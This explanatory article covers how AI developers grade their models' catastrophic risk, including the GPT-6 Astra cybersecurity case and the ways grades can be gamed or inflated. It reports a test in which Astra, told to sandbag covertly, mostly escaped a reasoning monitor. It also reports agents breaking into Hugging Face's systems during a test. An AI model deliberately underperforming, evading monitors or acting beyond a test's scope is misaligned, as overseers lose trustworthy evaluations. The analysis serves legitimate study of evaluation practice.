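# Low, Medium, High and Critical: how AI developers grade their own risks, and whether the grades can be gamed

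## What are AI risk grades, and what depends on them?

An AI risk grade is a developer's label for how much serious harm an AI model's abilities could cause, often chosen from a few ordered levels such as Low, Medium, High and Critical. Developers define the levels in published safety frameworks and report a model's grade in its system card, a document that also describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for serious harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Because the company that builds the model also writes the scale and decides the grade, it can bias the result and sometimes has a motive to do so.

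The sample scorecard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's framework, covers five categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy, meaning the ability to act and keep going without human direction; and "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody has yet identified. Each category gets two grades, each of which can be Low, Medium, High or Critical. The pre-mitigation grade describes the model before OpenAI applies safeguards, and testers are supposed to look for the worst it can do, including with versions they have specially trained for misuse. The post-mitigation grade describes the model with its safeguards in place. In the sample, persuasion and autonomy fall from Medium to Low, and the other categories are Low throughout. OpenAI labelled these grades as illustrative, and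 the test results that follow the scorecard have the letters X and Y in place of percentages.

Each grade has a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to receive it. For persuasion, a Low model writes material about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a Medium model matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. A High model has the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. The grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but does not measure the distances between them. The jump from Medium to High, for example, looks much larger than the jump from Low to Medium. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

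OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade is Medium or below, and may develop it further only if that grade is High or below. A forecast that a model will exceed one of these limits is enough to start work on safeguards. If the pre-mitigation grade is High or above, OpenAI also has to harden its security against theft of the model. In one of the document's example scenarios, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. OpenAI then can't deploy it until safeguards bring the grade down to Medium, and has to protect it from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

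Both rules are somewhat flexible. Releasing a model only to trusted parties can count as a safeguard that lowers the model's grade, and work that makes a model safer may continue even if the model is graded Critical. By default, the chief executive or someone they name makes the decisions, but the board can reverse them.

### What a grade can cost

Reaching a higher grade can lead to extra security work, delay, restricted access or a halt. OpenAI faced most of these in the summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A precautionary grade is a higher grade that a developer gives only because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that threshold. OpenAI stopped just short of giving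 Astra a precautionary grade in August, but it acted in much the same way by pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that meeting the company's new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of workloads were still on hold, and monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools came directly from the finding of 7 August. However, OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in response to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra had no part in that incident, so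 the pause did not follow from its grade.

The Critical grade came on 1 September. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that only a small group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own security flaws.

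OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model graded Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The grade affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but did not prevent the release. Developers also don't always have a commercial interest in a low grade, because a high one advertises how powerful the model is.

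A delay hurts a company more when its rivals do not also delay. In November 2026, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from a pause in September as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That pause was for safety and security work, not because of a new grade, but a delay imposed by a grade would create the same kind of disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer stops to add protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

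The frameworks also carry some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these frameworks.

### The scales now in use

When OpenAI launched its scorecard, Aleksander Madry, then its head of preparedness, hoped that "everyone will do some form of this", Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* reported. Other developers published frameworks, but they did not agree on a common scale. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework, for example, when deciding which risks to track.

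OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, although it announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. A separate document covers the company's legal duties, and when OpenAI (2026) introduced that document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's current approach and was updated in April 2026 for version 3.1. The three companies' steps have different names and describe different things.

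| Developer | Names of the steps | What the scale describes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Capability; a separate assessment covers the safeguards | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic | No ordered grades; named thresholds, such as "Automated R&D in key domains" | Capability and, for some risks, how people use the system; Risk Reports assess the overall risk | Anthropic itself, with outside review of some Risk Reports |
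| Google DeepMind, as Flynn and colleagues describe it | Tracked Capability Level, Critical Capability Level | Capability without safeguards; safety case reviews assess how far safeguards reduce the risk | Google DeepMind itself |

A grade can describe what a model is able to do, how much risk remains after safeguards, or how strong the safeguards are. OpenAI's High and Critical grades now describe ability. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems is High in cybersecurity however well OpenAI guards it. To inform the release decision, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report and judges the risk that remains. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* renames the old scorecard the Capabilities Report. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels also describe ability. They mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened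 risk of severe harm without added protections. The newer Tracked Capability Levels are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner.

Anthropic's best-known labels are the AI Safety Levels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standards attached to those levels were sets of technical and operational measures, so "ASL-3" graded the protections around a model rather than the danger the model posed. The current policy still uses "ASL-3" to name a set of protections, but it calls for a written argument that a model is safe where it once relied on levels. Anthropic says it made this change because nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. An OpenAI "High" and an Anthropic "ASL-3" therefore refer to different things, and a table that ranked companies by them would be meaningless.

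### Grades for models and grades for organisations

All the scales above produce a developer's risk grade, which is a company's judgement of its own model or of the protections around it. A maturity self-rating is an organisation's own grade for how developed its risk management is, for instance whether it has a plan for incidents, whether staff have rehearsed the plan, and whether anyone checks the results. A company with excellent procedures may still have a very dangerous model, so one grade can't be inferred from the other.

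Anthropic does something close to a maturity self-rating with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals and promises that the company will grade its own progress towards them. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had achieved two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic is checking off goals rather than rating itself on a scale, but this is again a company assessing itself.

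Outsiders can also grade a company or its models. A campaign group might give each developer a letter from A to F, or a government institute might publish its own view of how dangerous a model is. An outside grader has less reason to flatter the company, but usually sees less of the evidence. Outside review of a company's own grade is different, because the company still issues the grade. OpenAI promised in 2023 that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, at intervals its own advisory group would set, and Anthropic has outside experts review some of its Risk Reports.

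Whether an organisation benefits from a high or low grade depends on what is being graded. A developer that wants to release a model quickly benefits from a low risk grade, while an organisation that wants to reassure customers or regulators benefits from a high maturity grade.

### Three ways a grade can mislead

Boundary gaming means choosing tests, effort or interpretation so that a result falls on the convenient side of a line between grades. Capability thresholds are written in words, but tests produce numbers, so a developer may set a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting it to show its full ability through better prompts, more attempts or extra training. Suppose a company treats 60% on a set of hacking tasks as the warning sign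 for High. Its model scores 57% with one attempt at each task. The testers know that ten attempts would take it past 60%, so they stop at one, and the company publishes a grade of Medium.

Redefinition is a change between versions of a framework in what a grade means, covers or requires. For example, a framework might grade a model High if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and the next version might require that it also exploit them without help. A model that can find the flaws but can't exploit them without help would then drop from High to Medium without having changed. The new definition may well be better, if finding flaws turned out to cause little harm by itself. But a reader who compares the two grades will think that the danger has fallen.

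Rating inflation covers any grade that is more favourable to the rated party than the evidence supports. A risk grade is inflated if it is too low, and a maturity grade if it is too high. For example, a hospital trust might give itself four out of five for its handling of AI incidents. Its own guide requires yearly rehearsals of incident plans for that score, but its last rehearsal was three years ago. The score is inflated whether the manager who entered it lied, misread the guide or assumed that somebody was running the rehearsals.

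Gaming is a stronger charge than inflation or redefinition because it implies intent, and intent is rarely clear from a published grade alone. The model in the hacking example would also have been graded Medium if the testers had run out of time or had not known that more attempts would help. Such shortfalls do occur. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and taking the best. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone was aiming for a particular grade.

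Grading also involves judgement, which makes gaming harder to identify. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two honest assessors could disagree about such a case. The blogger thezvi had earlier observed, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the scheme depends on people "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". To show that a company had gamed a grade, an outsider would normally need evidence beyond the grade itself, such as test runs the company left out, earlier drafts of the assessment, or testimony from someone involved.

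## How does a model get its grade?

OpenAI grades a model using automated tests and expert opinion, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out the steps.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies to a model. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any AI agent that is a substantial advance on earlier ones, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. An existing model needs a new assessment if OpenAI makes a major change to how people can use it, for example by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Smaller updates require a new assessment only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, decides unclear cases.

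Every covered model then takes a set of automated tests with indicative thresholds. One of Astra's biology tests, for example, has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored. Astra scored 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This suggests that Astra can give useful laboratory advice, but doesn't show whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is what the High threshold describes.

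Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, note anything that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, the group compares the scores with thresholds and also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", such as evidence about how sound the tests are. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The deep dive is optional, and the group may clear the model without one if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds.

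The group only makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without one. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, so members advise on grades that may affect the launch plans of the people who appointed them. The board is the main check on leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

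For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk and its reasons for deploying the model, although it may summarise or redact them. It does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report or the group's recommendation.

### How Astra reached Critical

Under Version 2, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways, both involving hardened systems, which have strong defences against attack. It qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

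OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It cited a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, but published no scores. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and designated the model Critical.

Part of that evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack, and full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts takes control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test is now too easy to measure the full extent of the model's ability.

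Some of Astra's success may also have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers gave it, then used a different one that it recalled from public records. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to test material during training, known as contamination, may have inflated the results. It therefore built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. OpenAI described Astra's success rate on this set as much higher than that of its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, on the website noze, gives the rates as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol.

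The drop from 100% to 39% may not be due to contamination alone. The newer figures appear to count only attacks that took full control, while ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and the newer flaws may be harder. But Astra succeeded more than three times as often as its predecessor on flaws it could not have memorised, which is better evidence of a real advance than the perfect score. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

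The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold came from OpenAI's own security experts. They told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and let it run up to 64 subagents at once. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

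These successes cover only two targets, and the threshold requires "many". An internal test built almost entirely on zero-days gave some evidence of breadth, with Astra breaking into 10 of 22 pieces of software and Sol into one. However, these were individual components in a laboratory, not whole critical systems, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had to decide whether these results met the requirement of "many hardened" systems, and it chose the higher grade.

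In November 2026, OpenAI also graded GPT-6 Cyber Critical. This model is a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. The news outlet CNA reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been graded High. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, and 588 of them were previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of attacks on remote targets, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This grading decision was probably easier than the one about Astra, because GPT-6 Cyber started from a model that was already Critical.

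The High grade for GPT-5.6 Cyber is harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find two V8 flaws that an attacker could combine to escape Chrome's defences, as well as serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and another kernel, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). One difference from Astra may be how much the researchers guided the model, since the first route to Critical rules out human intervention. Version 2 also does not define how many systems count as "many", so its wording alone does not settle whether High is the right grade.

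### Where judgement enters

Five choices can change a grade without any change in the model's abilities: which version to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, which tests to use as proxies for the danger, where to set the indicative thresholds, and how to read mixed results.

Which version of a model is tested matters because models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like a failure in the scores. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes a test of remote attacks in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused every task, even with Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI offers for defensive security work. Its score of zero isn't evidence that it lacked the ability. Version 2 therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

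When a model refuses to answer test questions, OpenAI can adjust its score, which can move the result across a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This method deliberately overestimates the model's ability to reduce the chance of giving it too low a grade.

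Elicitation can make a similar difference. In a test of working out how programs function without their source code, Astra solved 88% of the problems on the first attempt and 99% within four, according to noze. Extra effort can also change how models compare. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber on ExploitBench when each had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. OpenAI's experts would have had no working attack to report if they had stopped the browser assessment after a day. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because more time or better tools might reveal more.

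Testers also need proxies, since they can't have a model build a real biological weapon to see whether it works. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology, a model predicts how mutations affect a well-studied human protein that poses no threat. The assumption is that a model that can't do this probably can't design a dangerous new pathogen either. Cybersecurity tests can be more direct, because testers can let a model attack real software in a laboratory.

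Proxies can also become unreliable over time. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three older tests for Critical ability in biology and added three new ones. One of the retired tests hid how many of the five proteins in each question were correct, but some earlier versions of the model inferred from a label in the test's software that only one was. Changing tests could change a grade, but it did not change Astra's. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the retired tests, and those were below their indicative thresholds too.

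OpenAI bases its indicative thresholds for High in biology on how well human experts do. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22%, but OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, which is much harder to cross. The thresholds for Critical are based on less evidence. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the thresholds preliminary.

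Even with good tests and thresholds, someone has to combine the results. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy and may retire them. That would leave one result above the threshold and one below. Version 2 has no formula for such cases and leaves them to the holistic judgement of the Safety Advisory Group.

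An outsider can check some of these choices in Astra's system card, but not all of them.

| Choice | What the card reveals | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Where OpenAI used a version trained not to refuse; biology scores before and after adjusting for refusals | How that version behaves, since only selected testers can use it |
| Elicitation | Attempts, tools, reasoning effort or hours for many of the tests | What more effort would have found, or whether there were runs that OpenAI left out |
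| Proxies | What each test measures, and why OpenAI retired some | The questions and data in private tests |
| Indicative thresholds | Figures for the biology tests, but none in the text for cybersecurity | Whether OpenAI fixed the new thresholds before it saw the scores |
| Mixed results | Individual results, including ones that point the other way | How the Safety Advisory Group weighed them |

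The missing thresholds for cybersecurity matter little for Astra, because OpenAI gave it the highest grade anyway. For a model graded High, the thresholds would help readers judge how close it came to Critical. The category of AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research, has a similar gap. OpenAI reports that Astra's score of 78% on a debugging test was below the indicative threshold for High, but the text doesn't give that threshold.

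### When a developer can't rule out the higher grade

A precautionary grade reverses the burden of proof. Normally, a model keeps the lower grade until the evidence shows that it has crossed the threshold. Under a precautionary approach, it gets the higher grade unless the developer can show that it hasn't crossed the threshold, so gaps in the evidence favour the higher grade instead of the lower one.

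After finding three of Astra's four biology scores above their indicative thresholds, OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It had used similar language in July in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI had prepared for this in cybersecurity after its models' scores in hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High.

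This approach also gives developers a reason to test well, because they need thorough tests to avoid the restrictions that come with the higher grade. When the lower grade is the default, a developer that tests poorly is more likely to get the grade that suits it. The drawback of defaulting to the higher grade is that some harmless models will be restricted too.

Ruling out a threshold is harder when a model can hide its abilities. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it tends to sandbag on its own. But it weakens the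 evidence for low grades in particular, because a model can deliberately fail to break into a browser, whereas breaking in shows that it has the ability.

Version 2 does not specify how much doubt justifies a precautionary grade, so OpenAI still chooses where to apply one. It treated Astra as High in biology on mixed evidence, but decided the model did not need a Critical grade because it missed the indicative thresholds on all four current tests. A reader who sees only the label "High" also can't tell whether OpenAI demonstrated the ability or merely couldn't rule it out. In one part of Astra's system card, OpenAI states that it "determined" that the model reaches High in biology, and it explains only later that the grade is a precaution.

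## What does a four-step scale leave out, and would numbers be better?

A four-step scale can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but not by how much. Suppose a developer could measure each model's yearly probability of causing severe harm, and High covered everything from 0.1% to 10%. Models at 0.11% and 9% would both be High, although one risk is about 82 times the other. A model at 0.09% would be Medium, although it is almost as risky as the one at 0.11%. OpenAI's grades describe ability rather than probability, but any scale that divides a continuous quantity into a few bands has the same problem.

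An ordinal scale still lets a reader sort models by grade, count how many are High or above, or find the middle grade in a list. Adding and averaging don't work, because they depend on the distances between the steps. Suppose one company has two Medium models, and another has one Low and one High. If the grades count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both companies average 2. If they count as 1, 2, 10 and 100, the averages are 2 and 5.5. Both sets of numbers keep the grades in order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer either.

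Combining ordinal ratings can reverse a ranking. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* gives an example with two imaginary bioweapons, each scored from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, and agent B scores 4 on all three. If 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high, A has two mediums and a high while B has three mediums, so A looks worse. But if the risk is the product of the three scores, B is worse, with 64 to A's 54.

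### What researchers found wrong with risk matrices

Most research on this problem concerns risk matrices, which are grids with a hazard's frequency on one axis and its severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger.

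A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Cox showed that it can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent hazards tend to be milder. For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a hazard is Low if both are below 0.5 and Medium if one of them is above. Take hazards whose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. One with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is Low, and its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. One with frequency 0.05 and severity 0.7 is Medium, but its risk is only 0.035. In this group every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one, so anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a Medium and a Low would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

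Negative correlations between frequency and severity are quite common in practice, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof. Computer crime probably fits the pattern, since minor fraud is constant and attacks that disable a country's infrastructure are rare.

OpenAI's cybersecurity scale has only one axis, so this reversal can't happen within it. It could happen if someone used a grid to combine the grade with a second rating, such as the strength of a model's safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the two by judgement instead. Two of Cox's other criticisms do apply to a single scale. Very different risks can share a rating, and people can rate the same risk differently because the categories need interpretation. For example, raters have to decide how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

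The choice of scale can matter as much as the risks themselves. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry, in a paper summarized by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. One matrix put every loss above $20 million in its top category, so a loss just above $20 million would get the same score as a $50 billion one. Of 30 papers that recommended matrices, 25 gave worse outcomes higher scores and five gave them lower scores.

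That difference can change which risk ranks first. Suppose a company scores probability and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Risk A has probability 1 and consequence 5, and risk B has probability 2 and consequence 3, so B is worse, by 6 to 5. If the company reverses both scales so that 1 is the worst score, A becomes 5 times 1 and B becomes 4 times 3. A lower product now means a more serious risk, so A is worse, by 5 to 12. Thomas and colleagues also moved the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could substantially reorder the priorities.

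They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Better design may help, though. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose scales follow the exponential growth of risk and whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. People who used it in a study got 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks right, which is still a modest score for a tool meant to help with such comparisons. The UK government used a matrix of this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

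### How differently people read the same word

Verbal labels lose more information when people read them. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. They asked 223 people to read sentences from one of the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Some participants had the official definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside the sentence.

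People's estimates for the same phrase varied widely, and many fell outside the official range. Estimates tended towards 50%, so readers took strong statements to be weaker than intended. Including the numbers in the sentence brought estimates closer to the official meaning. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern across 24 countries.

Unlike these phrases, each AI grade has a written threshold that describes an ability. But a reader of a news story may see only the word "High" and take it to mean that a disaster is likely, that the model is unusually powerful, or that the company is being careful. The climate experiments suggest that publishing the definition elsewhere won't fully prevent this confusion, and that it should appear next to the label.

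### Five months of High

OpenAI gave the same cybersecurity grade to four increasingly able models between February and July 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first, a programming model. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI changed its tests during this period, so no test covers all four models in the same way. The table includes only results that are reasonably comparable within a row.

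| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, OpenAI's simulated network attacks | 80% | 73% | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's long attack scenarios | None solved | 11% | About 25% | 28% |
| The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | – | – | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on current software and hardware | – | – | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |

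The Last Ones provides the clearest evidence of progress within the grade, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported results for both models on the same simulation. Sol completed the attack more than three times as often as GPT-5.5. The simulation is simpler and smaller than a real company's network, so the result doesn't mean Sol is three times as dangerous. The CyScenarioBench row covers a longer period but is less reliable, because Irregular may have used different tools or settings for different models.

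Results on the hacking challenges in OpenAI's internal test are another sign of the spread. By July most of the older challenges had become too easy, so OpenAI chose 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7% on them. Choosing challenges that one model found hard exaggerates its weakness somewhat, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. OpenAI also graded two less capable models in the GPT-5.6 series, Terra and Luna, as High, so the grade covered a wide range of ability even within one launch.

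OpenAI also grew more confident in the grade as the evidence became much stronger, but the label stayed the same. In February, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but it couldn't rule this out. By July, OpenAI had watched Sol run research campaigns lasting several days against widely used, well-protected software. Sol found credible flaws and partly exploited some of them, but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as important evidence for High and as evidence against Critical.

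The models on either side of the line were closer together on some tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. It matched GPT-5.3-Codex on professional hacking challenges and scored 87% to its successor's 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure how consistently a model succeeds, and said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked consistency. The three-point difference may therefore have helped to decide the grade, and small differences like this can give developers a reason to care which side of a line a model lands on.

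GPT-5.3-Codex did improve elsewhere, from 53% to 80% on Cyber Range. But Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the two models as "materially similar" overall and calls the High grade "a conservative deployment posture", meaning a cautious way to release a model rather than a finding about what it can do.

A system card can supply some of the information that the grade leaves out. For Astra, OpenAI published biology scores next to the indicative thresholds for Critical. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus's outer shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the better of its two scores was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. Astra came closer to the threshold on the virus-shell test, but the tests use different measures, so nobody can average the gaps into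 an overall distance from Critical.

### The case for coarse grades

The main argument for a short scale is that the decisions based on it are also coarse. A company either releases a model or holds it back, and either requires extra security or doesn't. A team that has agreed in advance what High requires can start work as soon as a model gets that grade. If the model gets a score of 63.7 instead, somebody first has to decide what that score requires, and by then they may want to protect a launch date.

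Coarse grades are also quick to produce and easy to explain. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends risk matrices, arguing that they present complicated risks concisely and produce timely results in a workshop. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can use them to produce misleading ratings.

Precise scores can seem more certain than they are. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, OpenAI reported 95.0% for Sol, plus or minus 9.8 points, and 85.0% for GPT-5.5, plus or minus 11.6. Those ranges overlap considerably. The scores also depend on the version of the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 only 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks. Comparing that figure with Sol's 95.0% would greatly overstate the improvement.

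Two tests can also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on Cyber Range but better on CyScenarioBench. The seven-point gap on Cyber Range came from one of 15 scenarios, in which the model had to get past a firewall. OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as closely matching its predecessor and gave it the same grade. A single overall score would have put one model ahead, and the order would have depended on how OpenAI weighted the tests.

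Small errors and manipulations are also less likely to change a grade on a coarse scale. Suppose testers can raise or lower a model's risk score by three points through their choice of prompts. On a 100-point scale, a developer that wants to look safer can take three points off any model's score. If the only line is at 60, those three points make no difference to a model at 40 or 80, but they move a model at 61 into the lower grade. Coarse grades make fewer scores worth manipulating, but increase the reward for manipulating those near a line.

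### When less detail can tell readers more

Economists have found conditions in which a few broad grades convey more than exact scores. In the best-known model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an informed party advises another party whose goals differ slightly from its own. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator wants restrictions to match the danger exactly, but the developer wants them 0.1 lower.

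The regulator can't trust an exact number, because the developer wants restrictions 0.1 below the danger. If the danger is 0.8, the developer reports 0.7. Once the regulator learns to add 0.1, the developer reports 0.6, and so on until the reports mean nothing. But two broad grades can work, one for dangers below 0.7 and one for dangers above it. The regulator sets restrictions at the average danger in each band, which is 0.35 for the lower grade and 0.85 for the higher if every level of danger from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A developer whose model is at 0.8 wants restrictions of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it honestly reports the higher grade. A developer at 0.6 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it reports the lower grade, which is also accurate.

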